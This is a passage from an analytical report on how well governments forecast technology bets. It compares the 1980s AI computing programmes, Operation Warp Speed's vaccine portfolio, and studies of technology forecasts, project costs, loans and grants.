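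The first official audit of the Alvey programme came too early to settle whether it had worked. The National Audit Office's value-for-money report, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology*, appeared in March 1988, three months before the programme was due to end. Brian Oakley, who directed Alvey from 1983 to 1987, gave a mixed verdict in *Look Back in Alvey*. He credited the programme with better collaboration between industry and universities and with a pool of highly skilled people, but he thought its overall impact had fallen short because government support for research could not build a high-technology industry on its own. This admission is more convincing than the praise, since a director has reasons to defend his programme. Alvey's research could have gone to plan and still left British companies unable to sell it, so the main error was the forecast that research would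 make them competitive.

### The right goal by the wrong route

The AI boom of the 2020s bore out the 1980s programmes' forecast that their goal was valuable and attainable, but not their forecast of how to reach it. The boom came from systems that learn from examples, whereas the Japanese project and the core of the American one relied on people writing down rules.

Expert systems often worked well for one narrow task. DARPA wanted a general system that could take in new rules and work in any field, and it planned for as many as 30,000 rules. Roland and Shiman found that developers never combined the necessary abilities in one general program. Computer vision had the same problem, since no single method could consistently turn camera data into a description of a scene.

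Jacob Schwartz, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1987 to 1989, compared the quest for AI to rowing to the moon, a place people could reach, but not by rowing, however many oarsmen they used. He cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989 and favoured parallel computers instead. DARPA's programme had already suffered budget crises, and it went through at least eight management schemes, so withdrawal of support and poor execution both played a part in its failure. But Roland and Shiman doubt that any plan could have connected components that nobody had yet invented. In Japan, ICOT had steady support and built its prototype but still failed to change computing, so both programmes are better judged as failures of forecasting.

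People can easily mistake evidence that a goal is worthwhile for evidence about how to reach it. American officials used Japan's programme to win money from Congress, much as British ministers had used the prospect of an American supersonic airliner. But Japan's spending showed only that Japanese officials believed in logic machines, not that the machines would work.

Strategic Computing funded dozens of projects, but its most ambitious products needed nearly all the parts to work, so the projects did not spread the risk across competing routes to machine intelligence.

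### What the programmes left behind

Defenders of the programmes point to trained people, parallel computing and progress in speech and vision. This defence is consistent with DARPA's stated aims in 1983, which included a broad base of technology and more qualified researchers.

By late 1988 DARPA estimated that it had helped 100 people earn doctorates in computer science and 120 earn master's degrees. Some of those students would have found other funding. Roland and Shiman nevertheless rate the support for researchers among the programme's clearest successes. That support included a service, begun before 1983, that manufactured chips designed in universities.

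DARPA also paid for early parallel computers such as the Connection Machine, which had about 65,000 simple processors. By 1988 its second version could sustain 2–10 billion calculations a second on large problems. These machines showed that parallel computing could be useful, but they were very hard to program. In 1993 Congress's auditors criticised DARPA for overemphasising hardware while the software was still primitive, and for favouring two suppliers. One of them, the maker of the Connection Machine, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Large parallel computers later became standard, though several government programmes and companies share the credit.

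Speech recognition is the strongest case. In 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words with more than 90% accuracy as people spoke, a year ahead of the plan. This progress came from statistical methods, in which programs estimated from recordings how likely each sequence of sounds was for each word, instead of following rules written by experts. DARPA's *Breakthrough Technologies* (2015) counts automated voice recognition among the agency's successes. DARPA deserves only part of the credit, because researchers elsewhere had developed the key statistical methods, some of them while DARPA was cutting its speech budget in the 1970s.

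Annual funding for vision research rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million, and the work produced a series of test vehicles at Carnegie Mellon but no general method. The largest claim is that software used to plan military transport in the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI during the programme. Roland and Shiman report this as something people said, not as their own finding.

### Neural networks at the time

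In 1983 DARPA listed seven areas of recent progress that could produce machine intelligence, and neural networks were not among them. A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units until its answers match a set of examples. American researchers had largely abandoned neural networks after 1969, when a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limits of simple ones. A practical way to train more complex networks became widely known only in the mid-1980s.

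Schwartz began a small programme in neural modelling at DARPA while cutting expert systems. Carnegie Mellon researchers built ALVINN, a network that learned to steer by watching a person drive. It came too late for Martin Marietta's vehicle, but by 1991 it was driving on roads at more than 80 km/h, the speed DARPA had wanted by 1990. It only followed roads, a much easier task than crossing a battlefield. A German team had already reached 100 km/h on a motorway with hand-designed methods, though shadows and dirt could confuse its system. In 1992 Japan's trade ministry also included neural networks in its next large computing programme.

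Replacing rules with neural networks in 1983 would probably not have met the ten-year goals either. Neural networks became the leading method only around 2012, once researchers had fast parallel chips and very large collections of examples. But keeping a few research groups working on networks would have cost little compared with the $1 billion DARPA spent, and would have given DARPA a second approach.

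## American funding of COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020 the American government paid for six COVID-19 vaccines and needed only one or two of them to succeed, whereas DARPA's computing plan had needed all its parts to work.

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, four months after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense ran it together. By the end of 2020 they had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor.

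### Six vaccines of three types

A vaccine trains the immune system to recognise a virus before the person meets it. All six vaccines trained it on the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. They differed in how they delivered the spike:

- Pfizer (with the German company BioNTech) and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule carrying instructions from which the body's own cells make the spike. No licensed vaccine had used this method.
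- Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, and AstraZeneca (with Oxford University) put the instructions inside a harmless cold virus. Janssen had already used the method against Ebola.
- Novavax and Sanofi (with GSK) made the spike protein in factories and added an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Vaccines against hepatitis B work in a similar way.

Officials started with a list of about 100 candidates. To be chosen, a vaccine needed promising early data, a large trial that could begin between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

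Companies normally develop a vaccine in stages, because each stage costs more than the last and they want to know the vaccine still looks promising before paying for the next. Small trials test its safety and dose, and a large one, called phase 3, tests whether it prevents disease. Companies make it in bulk only after that. The Department of Defense's *Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process* gives 73 months for the typical process and 14 for the accelerated one. Companies saved most of that time by overlapping the stages and by making doses while the trials were still running. They still ran the early trials, and GAO found that all of them collected initial safety data before starting large ones.

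### What forecasters expected

In April 2020 Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, estimated that a vaccine would take at least 12 to 18 months. The New York Times (2020) called this a "rosy forecast", because no entirely new vaccine had taken less than four years. Law (2020) reported in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* that by late May Fauci saw a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of the year.

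Good Judgment is a company that pays people with strong forecasting records to make predictions. On 25 May 2020, its forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States would distribute enough doses of an approved vaccine for 25 million people by the end of March 2021, and a 37% chance that this would take until at least April 2022 (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2020). *Will we have a COVID-19 vaccine this year?* (Kahn, 2020) found in July that traders on Hypermind, a prediction market, put the chance of American approval in 2020 at less than one in three. Pictet, an asset manager, had told its clients that the chance of a vaccine by the end of the year was 80%.

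Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 28 vaccine experts, most of them Canadian, in late June for *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*. The table compares the experts' average forecast dates, listed in Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020), with what happened.

| Event | Best guess | Soonest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large trial reports results | March 2021 | December 2020 | November 2020 |
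| Vaccine available to people at high risk | March or April 2021 | February 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public | September or October 2021 | June 2021 | April 2021 |

All three events happened before even the average of the experts' soonest dates. The dates depend on each other, so this is closer to one error than to three, but the experts' ranges were clearly too narrow. The experts also gave the first large trial a 40% chance of failing.

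A forecaster writing for UnHerd, a British news site, thought that people had relied too much on how long vaccines normally take. The record of similar projects misled people here, though it would have warned sponsors of delays in other bets, because much of the usual delay came from companies waiting to spend money, and the government had removed the need to wait. In an August article for the site, the same forecaster gave a 58% chance that enough doses for 25 million people would arrive between October 2020 and March 2021, most likely around February, which was about right. As evidence came in, Good Judgment's forecasters raised their estimated chance of a large supply by April 2021 from 5% in the spring to 49% in August, 70% in September and 98% in December.

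### What the six vaccines did

Efficacy is the share of cases that a vaccine prevents in a trial. Pfizer gave its vaccine to about half of some 43,000 volunteers and a placebo to the rest. Of the first 170 people to fall ill with COVID-19, 162 were in the placebo group and eight in the vaccinated group. The efficacy was therefore 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, had asked for at least 50%.

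The awards in the table are the most that the government had agreed to pay each company by August 2020, including money for development.

| Vaccine | Award | Doses ordered | Efficacy in large trial | US emergency authorisation | Doses given in the US by May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | 100 million | 95% | 11 December 2020 | About 400 million |
| Moderna | $2.5 billion | 100 million | 94% | 18 December 2020 | About 250 million |
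| Janssen | $1.5 billion | 100 million | 66%, from one dose | 27 February 2021 | About 19 million |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | 300 million | 76% | Never | None |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | 100 million | 90% | July 2022 | Under 0.1 million |
| Sanofi | $2.1 billion | 100 million | First version too weak in older people | Never | None |

Up to $4.9 billion, or 45% of these awards, went to three companies whose vaccines played almost no part in the American campaign, although AstraZeneca's was authorised in Britain in December 2020 and widely used elsewhere. Paying for them meant the government did not have to know in advance which vaccines would succeed. The order in which the vaccines arrived would have been hard to guess, since the first two used a method that had never produced a licensed product, and the protein vaccines, which used a proven method, came last.

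Moncef Slaoui, the former drug company executive who led the scientific side of the programme, forecast the science well. He told CNN that he would not be surprised by a vaccine efficacy of about 90%, according to SouthGATV's *Operation Warp Speed leader says he expects coronavirus vaccine to be highly*. Fauci had told CNN in June that he would settle for 70–75%, KVIA reported. In September Slaoui correctly predicted that the FDA would authorise two vaccines by the end of the year (BioCentury, *Warp Speed's Slaoui expects two COVID-19 vaccines this year, rebuts Sen. Warren*, 2020).

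Officials hoped that enough people would become immune for the virus to stop spreading, which GAO thought would typically take 70–90% of the population. That hope proved wrong. The vaccines made the disease less severe, but vaccinated people could still catch and pass on the virus, and *An analysis of the waning effect of COVID-19 vaccinations* describes how protection faded. Most of the experts interviewed for *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) had expected that the earliest vaccines would not end the pandemic on their own.

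### Why the doses came late

HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020) gives the goal as delivering 300 million doses by January 2021. National Institutes of Health director Francis Collins called the plan "a stretch goal if there ever was one" (Neergaard and Miller, *Trump expresses confidence in 'warp speed' vaccine push as studies ramp up*, 2020). However, Slaoui said that early trial data had made him more confident of delivering "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020 (The Nation Thailand, *Trump promises hundreds of millions of coronavirus vaccines by January*), which made the target a forecast as well. It was earlier than the Defense Department's own chart implied, since the chart's 14 months from the publication of the virus's sequence end in March 2021.

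Officials gradually weakened the goal. By July they were aiming for "up to" 300 million doses in early 2021, according to testimony published as CDC's *Operation Warp Speed*. The later version of HHS's *Fact Sheet* set a January deadline for only the "initial doses."

Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a fifth of the original target. GAO attributed the shortfall to a lack of factories, trained staff and materials. Supplies that had usually arrived within a week took 4 to 12 weeks, because companies around the world were ordering the same things. The government sped up visas for foreign engineers, gave 18 supply contracts legal priority and asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people to check quality at two factories. Still, in early 2021 a contractor in Baltimore ruined about 15 million doses of Janssen's vaccine by contaminating them with an ingredient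 of AstraZeneca's.

Vaccination was slower still. Officials had expected to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but by 30 December only about 2.8 million had received a first dose, although the government had distributed more than 12 million doses. Supply then grew quickly, and the government had distributed nearly 200 million doses by the end of March and passed 300 million in late April, almost four months after the original target date. The target had overestimated how fast manufacturers could produce doses, but the delay was short by the standards of public technology bets.

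### The arithmetic of a portfolio

If each of the six competing vaccines in this portfolio had a 30% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all six would fail would be 0.7⁶, or 12%, so the chance of at least one success would be 88%. With a 10% chance each, which is roughly the share of all drugs entering trials that reach approval, the chance of at least one success would be only 47%.

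The outcomes were not independent, because two vaccines of the same type could fail for the same reason. Suppose each type has a 60% chance of being sound, and a vaccine of a sound type has a 50% chance of working, so each vaccine has a 30% chance overall. If all six vaccines were of one type, the chance of at least one success would be only 59%. With two vaccines of each of three types, it would be 83%, close to the 88% chance if all six outcomes were independent.

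Choosing different types of vaccine could not protect against a risk that all six shared, such as the spike protein being a poor target. The table shows how much a shared risk matters if each vaccine's overall chance of success stays at 30%.

| Chance that the spike is a poor target | Each vaccine's chance if it is a good target | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 88% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 75% |
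| 50% | 60% | 50% |

If there is a 20% chance that the target is poor, even a hundred vaccines aimed at it can't raise the chance of success above 80%. The government could have reduced this risk by funding a vaccine with a different target, but it did not.

A shared cause can also make several vaccines succeed together. Five of the six vaccines did well in large trials. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, at least five would succeed only about 1% of the time. With a 60% chance each, which is what experts surveyed in June implied for the first large trial, that figure rises to 23%. The vaccines were probably better candidates than most people thought in the spring, partly because the spike protein turned out to be an excellent target for all of them.

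### Paying for doses before the results

Paying early for vaccine doses wastes little if the vaccine works, because the government needs the doses anyway, but if the vaccine fails, the government throws them away. A $1 billion order for a vaccine with a 30% chance of success therefore wastes $0.7 billion on average.

Saving time was worth far more than this. The American economy produced about $21 trillion a year, so a vaccine that restored just 1% of output would be worth about $17.5 billion a month, more than the government had committed to the whole programme by the end of 2020. This estimate excludes the value of the lives saved. The virus had killed about 449,000 Americans by early February 2021.

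The calculation justifies even the sixth and last vaccine added. If each vaccine had an independent 30% chance of success, the sixth raised the chance of at least one success from 83% to 88%. If delay cost $17.5 billion a month, those five percentage points were worth about $0.9 billion for each month of delay avoided. A $1 billion order would therefore pay for itself if having no working vaccine meant a delay of more than about five weeks, and the delay would have been much longer.

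Pfizer paid for its own development and manufacturing, though its partner BioNTech had German public money. Under the contract, the American government owed Pfizer the $1.95 billion only for doses that the FDA had authorised, an arrangement that resembles the price guarantees for synthetic fuel. Pfizer might well have produced the first vaccine without the order, although Trump credited Operation Warp Speed with the company's result in remarks published by the White House in November 2020. Moderna, which was much smaller and had never brought a product to market, depended far more on public money.

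### What made the bet possible

Trials could measure whether the vaccine programme had met its goal, and officials had agreed on the measure before the results came in. DARPA had no comparable test of whether a machine could reason in any field. Concorde's engineers could measure its speed and range, but the project also needed sales to achieve its purpose.

The trials took only months. Moderna's large trial began on 27 July 2020, and Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November. The trials were fast partly because the virus was so widespread. A trial ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill, which might have taken years in a small outbreak. By contrast, ITER, the experimental fusion reactor, cannot test its main forecast until after 2039.

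The benefit of the vaccines was also far greater than their cost, so the government could afford to pay for failures. By contrast, official forecasts for synthetic fuel and Concorde had pointed to losses.

Publicly funded researchers had already done much of the difficult work. NIH scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and had learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. DARPA had given Moderna up to $25 million for mRNA research in 2013. Fusion and 1980s computing programmes, by contrast, had to make their main discoveries on a schedule.

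The government also bought the vaccines and gave them away, so their backers, unlike those of Concorde, synthetic fuel and Intel's factories, did not have to forecast what people would pay. Officials still had to persuade people to get vaccinated, and millions refused.

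## What larger samples of official forecasts show

Operation Warp Speed is unusual among famous technology bets because people remember it for succeeding. Concorde and the American synthetic fuels programme are famous partly because they failed, so anyone who judges governments by famous cases will judge them too harshly. For example, if 70 of 100 government-backed technologies succeed, but historians and journalists write about half of the failures and only a tenth of the successes, readers will hear of 15 failures and seven successes. The failure rate will seem to be about 68%, when it is actually 30%.

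People also tend to credit successes to firms. In 2010 the US Energy Department lent Tesla about $460 million for its first large factory, according to EFI Foundation's *Three Big Ideas for Modernizing DOE's Loan Programs*, but few people think of Tesla as a public technology bet. The same department backed Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011 owing about $530 million, and critics of government still cite it. Agencies also like to publish lists of their successes, which can bias the record in the government's favor.

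A fairer method is to start from a complete list, such as every topic in a survey or every applicant for a grant, and find out what happened to each. Several researchers have tried this, but all their lists have gaps.

### Whether a technology will arrive

Japan's government has one of the longest records of technology forecasts. About every five years since 1971, it has asked experts which technologies will arrive in the next 30 years, and when. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Their opinions tend to converge in the second round.

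The first five surveys, from 1971 to 1992, covered 4,320 topics, some repeated. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% had come true at least in part by the end of 2009. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers 1,596 later topics, most of them from the 1997 and 2001 surveys, and also reports about 70%.

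Both figures depend heavily on topics that only partly came true. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) shows the status of the topics roughly 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
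| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The questions got harder over time, so the fall in the first column is not evidence that the experts got worse. Topics that experts expected to come true soon fell from 24% of the first survey to less than 2% of the fifth. But the assessors were generous with the grade "partly realised". By the end of 2009 they had given it to artificial intelligence that mimics human thought and to a human effort to balance the Earth's heat budget. The assessors were members of the panels for the next survey, so they had some interest in showing that the earlier ones had been useful.

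A figure of 70% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing would have been right, because forecasters can score well by predicting things that are nearly certain. A small American exercise in 1981 avoided this problem by predicting that nine developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right 30 years later. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

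Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, tested 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Four to ten senior US Army scientists graded each forecast from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as achieved if anyone in the world was selling it, was using it, even experimentally, or had built a version that passed its tests. The forecasts averaged 0.76. Those about sensing, communications, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

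The forecasts came from five sources, including a novel, a magazine article and a scholar's book, and only one was an official army study. Kott and Perconti work for the army's research laboratory, which has a use for such forecasts. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. Some of the low scores result from contradictions within the sample. The novelist, Ralph Peters, expected both laser weapons and electromagnetic guns on aircraft by 2020, and the scholar, Michael O'Hanlon, expected neither. These four forecasts are among the nine about direct-fire weapons, the group with the lowest average score.

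Forecasts about information technology did better in other samples too. In Japan, a high share of computing and communications topics were fully realised, while energy and transport did badly even when partial successes counted. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, examined 100 forecasts that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications were right. Albright argues that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Planners of the 1980s computing programmes could see the same trend and still chose the wrong kind of machine, so a reliable trend helps forecasters predict what computers will be able to do more than how they will do it.

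These studies test whether a technology exists, a much easier test than a public bet has to pass. By Kott and Perconti's standard, forecasts of a supersonic airliner by 1976 and of a North Dakota plant that would turn coal into gas were both entirely true. The studies also leave out the technologies that forecasters missed. Kott and Perconti consider this their most serious limitation, because an army that fails to foresee a weapon may face an enemy that has it.

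### When it will arrive

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those for 11 years or more.

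These results look much worse than Kott and Perconti's 76%, but the two studies scored forecasts differently. If a forecast made in 2000 said a technology would arrive by 2020, and the technology arrived in 2008, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because 2008 is outside their window of 2014 to 2026.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, at predicting when. Forecasts in government documents were vaguer than others but about as accurate. The researchers had to interpret the vague forecasts before grading them, which could have made them look more or less accurate than they were.

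Forecasts in the sample were as likely to be too late as too early, which is surprising given how many fusion reactors, airliners and chip factories have been late. One explanation is that governments do not fund technologies at random. If officials compare ten technologies whose forecasts contain honest errors and choose the one that looks quickest and cheapest, they are likely to pick one whose forecasters were too optimistic, even if the ten forecasts taken together are not. The American rural broadband auction had the same weakness. Sponsors who need money make the problem worse because they have a motive to give early dates.

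Experts in Japan's surveys predicted some advances too early and others too late, though Yokoo's assessment did not compare predicted and actual years for every topic. In 1977, they expected that a way to stop cancer from spreading would exist by 1993. Each later survey gave a later date, and the 2009 survey put the development of a suitable drug in 2023 and its general use in 2032. In the sixth survey, experts said that cloning farm animals from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. They had answered just before February 1997, when scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep.

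Experts in the 1992 survey expected 46 life science topics to be realized after 2010, but 29 of them had been at least partly realized by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two distant topics arrived early. Yokoo suggests that the method suits steady progress better than breakthroughs, because the published date is the middle answer and hides the minority who foresaw a breakthrough. A government looking for possible surprises would therefore benefit from reading the outlying answers too.

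### What it will cost and how well it will run

The best evidence on first-of-a-kind plants comes from *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND study for the Energy Department. RAND collected confidential records of 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants that private companies had built in North America. Most of the plants used new technology, and 40 had usable cost estimates, 106 in all. RAND compared each estimate with the final cost after removing the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, later regulations and changes in what the plant was to produce.

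| Estimate | Error that planners usually allowed for | Average share of the final cost | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, during research | ±40% | 49% | 27–72% |
| Second | ±30% | 62% | 40–85% |
| Third | ±20% | 78% | 63–92% |
| Fourth | ±10% | 83% | 71–95% |
| Last, with engineering complete | ±5% | 93% | 85–101% |

The typical range is one standard deviation on either side of the average. When the first estimate was $100 million, the final cost was therefore usually between about $140 million and $370 million. Nearly all the errors were underestimates, although planners had expected errors in both directions.

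Three factors explained most of the variation: how much of the plant used commercially unproven technology, how well the company had defined the project and its site, and how complex the plant was. RAND's formula based on these factors came within ten percentage points of the true ratio for 83% of the estimates. The researchers fitted the formula to the same plants, so it would do worse on new ones, and they warned readers to use it with care. Still, planners could measure all three factors long before construction.

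The plants also produced less than their designers promised. Companies usually assumed that a plant would run at 85–95% of its design capacity. Of the 43 plants with production records, 22 were below 85% in the second six months of operation, and ten were at or below 50%. Plants with more new steps ran worse, and plants that handled solids did worse than those that handled only liquids and gases. Synthetic fuel plants were likely to underperform for both reasons, because they used new processes and handled coal or oil shale. RAND calculated that a $1.6 billion shale plant needed less than $40 a barrel to earn a 15% return if it ran at 85% of capacity, but more than $60 if it ran at 50%.

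RAND's sample leaves out projects that companies abandoned before finishing, because these have no final cost. Those projects were probably among the worst, so the true record is likely to be worse than the table shows. The companies in the sample were private, spent their own money and did not need voters' support, but they still underestimated costs. This is good evidence that political pressure is not the only cause.

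RAND's results also help interpret the much larger sample that Flyvbjerg and colleagues assembled, which measures overruns from the final decision to invest. Ministers often announce projects well before then, when RAND's results suggest estimates are much less accurate. Averages for each type of project also combine standard and new designs, so the average overrun for nuclear power probably understates the likely overrun for the first reactor of a new design.

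### Carbon capture demonstrations

Carbon capture and storage means collecting carbon dioxide at a power station or factory and storing it underground. GAO's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021) covers all 11 large demonstrations that the Energy Department chose under programmes it launched in 2009. Two withdrew before receiving any money. The department spent $1.1 billion on the other nine, and companies finished three of them.

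Eight of the projects involved coal. Only one, Petra Nova in Texas, was completed. It stopped in 2020 when economic conditions changed, and its owner restarted it in 2023. Of the three projects at industrial sites, such as chemical plants, two were finished and were still running in 2021. GAO attributed most of the difference to economics. Cheap natural gas had hurt coal power stations, and companies doubted that anyone would pay them to capture carbon. The department had wanted designs that electricity companies could readily copy, but they had little reason to copy a coal plant that loses money. The main error was thus in forecasting the price of a competing fuel, as it was for synthetic fuel.

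Poor oversight made the error more expensive. The department had divided each project into phases, with a spending limit for each phase and milestones to meet before the next. But it fully committed to the coal projects when it selected them. It then negotiated the agreements in under three months instead of up to a year, because it wanted to spend 2009 economic stimulus money quickly. When projects missed milestones, senior officials ordered staff to keep supporting them. The department spent $472 million on defining and designing four facilities that were never built, almost $300 million more than it had planned for those phases.

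For the industrial projects, the department first paid for limited early work and made companies apply again for the rest. This probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much, because the industrial projects also faced better economics. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because two of the eight coal projects were halves of one scheme, a power plant and its pipeline, and cheap gas hurt all eight at once. GAO relied partly on officials and companies, who had reason to blame the gas market instead of themselves, and it heard from people at only five of the nine funded projects.

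### Losses on loans

A lender has to forecast how much a group of borrowers will fail to repay, but not which of them will default. American agencies must estimate a loan's long-term cost to the government before making it. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) puts the expected cost of a planned $5.25 billion in new vehicle loans at $287 million, or 5.5%.

Actual losses so far look lower. By the end of September 2025 the department had paid out $49.0 billion through its loan programmes, and its *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary* puts actual and estimated losses at $1.03 billion, or 2.1%. But borrowers had repaid only $17.3 billion of principal, so about $31 billion was still outstanding and some of it could still be lost. Losses are 5.6% of the money already repaid or lost, but that figure is probably too high, because weak companies tend to default early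 while healthy ones repay over decades. The true rate most likely lies between 2.1% and 5.6%, so the evidence does not suggest that officials badly underestimated the risk. The $6.2 billion that borrowers had paid in interest is not a profit, because the government has to pay interest on the money it borrows to lend.

Solyndra accounts for about half of the losses. It made tube-shaped solar panels that needed no silicon, which was a good plan as long as silicon was expensive. The price of silicon collapsed, ordinary panels became cheap, and Solyndra could not compete. Tesla borrowed at about the same time and repaid in 2013, nine years early. The loan had given the government an option on Tesla shares, but early repayment cancelled it, so taxpayers earned only interest. Because a lender can lose everything on a bad loan and gains little from a good one, a loan portfolio may be better for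 the country than its accounts show. The department's loans also helped finance the first five American solar farms larger than 100 megawatts, according to the EFI Foundation, but nobody knows how many of these projects would have found private money.

The record may not get much clearer. In January 2026 the department said it was cancelling or revising $83.6 billion of loans and commitments, more than 80% of what the Biden administration had approved (Tamborrino 2026, *Energy Department touts $84B in cuts, changes to loan portfolio*). So many of the forecasts behind those loans will never be tested. GAO also found in 2025 that the loan office did not comprehensively evaluate how it reviews applications, because officials did not consider the process high-risk.

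### Which firms will succeed

The Energy Department also gives small companies grants to test new technology. Companies compete within narrow topics, such as solar-powered desalination. Three outside experts review each proposal for its scientific strength, the company's ability to do the work, and its commercial promise. Officials then rank the applicants without knowing how many a separate office will decide to fund.

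Howell used these rankings in *Financing Innovation* (2017) to measure what the grants achieved. If a competition has two winners, the second- and third-ranked companies are probably much alike except that only one received money, so a difference in their later success can be attributed to the grant. An early version of the paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), draws on 7,436 applicants between 1983 and 2013, though the rankings begin only in 1995. Competitions averaged about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. A first grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and of earning revenue from 52% to 63%.

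Howell found that, among companies that received the same decision, those that officials had ranked higher did no better afterwards. She concludes that the grants worked because they let companies build something and show investors that it functioned, and that official approval mattered little. Nearly all of the thirty venture capitalists she interviewed said they learned nothing about a company's quality from its winning a grant.

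The finding covers only applicants already judged fundable, so officials may well have been able to spot hopeless proposals. It also rests on private measures of success such as revenue, and an official might reasonably rank a company highly because its technology would cut pollution. But commercial promise was one of the three criteria, so if reviewers could judge commercial promise, their rankings should have had some connection with revenue.

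Winners could apply for a second, larger grant of about $1 million, but NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's own summary of her research, reports that it had no measurable effect except a small rise in patents weighted by how often others cite them. Almost 40% of first-round winners never applied for the second grant. In the 2014 data, just over half of the winners that had already attracted venture capital did not apply, so the second round lost many of the strongest companies. Howell suggests moving money from the second round to a larger number of small first grants, especially for young companies and first-time applicants. *America's Seed Fund* (Cohen et al., 2026) adds that the department's grants can also stimulate innovation at other firms, which a comparison of winners with losers would miss.

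### How far each kind of forecast can be trusted

Officials and their experts are best at forecasting the general direction of technology. They can usually name technologies that will exist in some form in 20 or 30 years, especially in computing and communications. That is enough to help a department choose promising fields for research spending, but not to justify a factory or an airliner, because a technology can arrive when forecast and still not sell.

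Cost forecasts are much worse, but they are easier to correct because they tend to be too low. An official who knows that research-stage estimates average half of the final cost can double them. By RAND's figures, the final cost would still typically fall between 70% and 185% of the doubled estimate, so the official should also ask how much of the design is new and how much of the engineering is finished.

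Dates are harder to correct. In a broad sample, some are too early and others too late, so adding a few years to every forecast would not make them more accurate on average. Adding time does make sense for a project proposed by its own sponsor, because sponsors' dates are mostly too early. For other projects, forecasters should give a wide range of dates.

Governments are weakest at choosing among plausible firms, and no correction can help when a ranking contains no information. A government can still forecast the losses of a large group of borrowers reasonably well without knowing which of them will fail. It can also pay many companies a little to build prototypes and see which ones work before offering any of them a large sum.

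## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Averages from large samples don't show how one bad forecast leads to another within a single bet. The table compares official expectations with results in the seven cases. Supersonic aircraft take two rows because Concorde went ahead despite its doubters, while the American aircraft was cancelled. The last column gives the main reason each bet fell short of its government's original stated purpose.

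| Bet | Feasibility | Cost and date | Demand | Rivals | Lasting support | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde, 1962 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Forecasting |
| American supersonic aircraft, 1963 | Untested | Wrong | Doubtful | Doubtful | Wrong | Withdrawal, probably forecasting too |
| American synthetic fuels, 1980 | Mostly right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Forecasting, some execution |
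| American fusion plan, 1976 | Untested | Doubtful | Untested | Untested | Wrong | Withdrawal, probably forecasting too |
| Australian broadband, 2009 and 2013 | Right | Wrong | Roughly right | Partly wrong | Wrong | Execution and withdrawal, then a low cost forecast |
| American chip factories, 2022 | Right | Mostly wrong | Too low | Open | Partly right | Too early to judge |
| Computing in Japan and America, 1980s | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right in Japan, wrong in America | Forecasting |
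| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | Right | Date wrong by four months | Mostly right | No outside rival | Right | Met its main purpose |

"Untested" means that nobody has yet been able to compare the forecast with a result, and "doubtful" that the evidence points against it.

### Verdicts open to dispute

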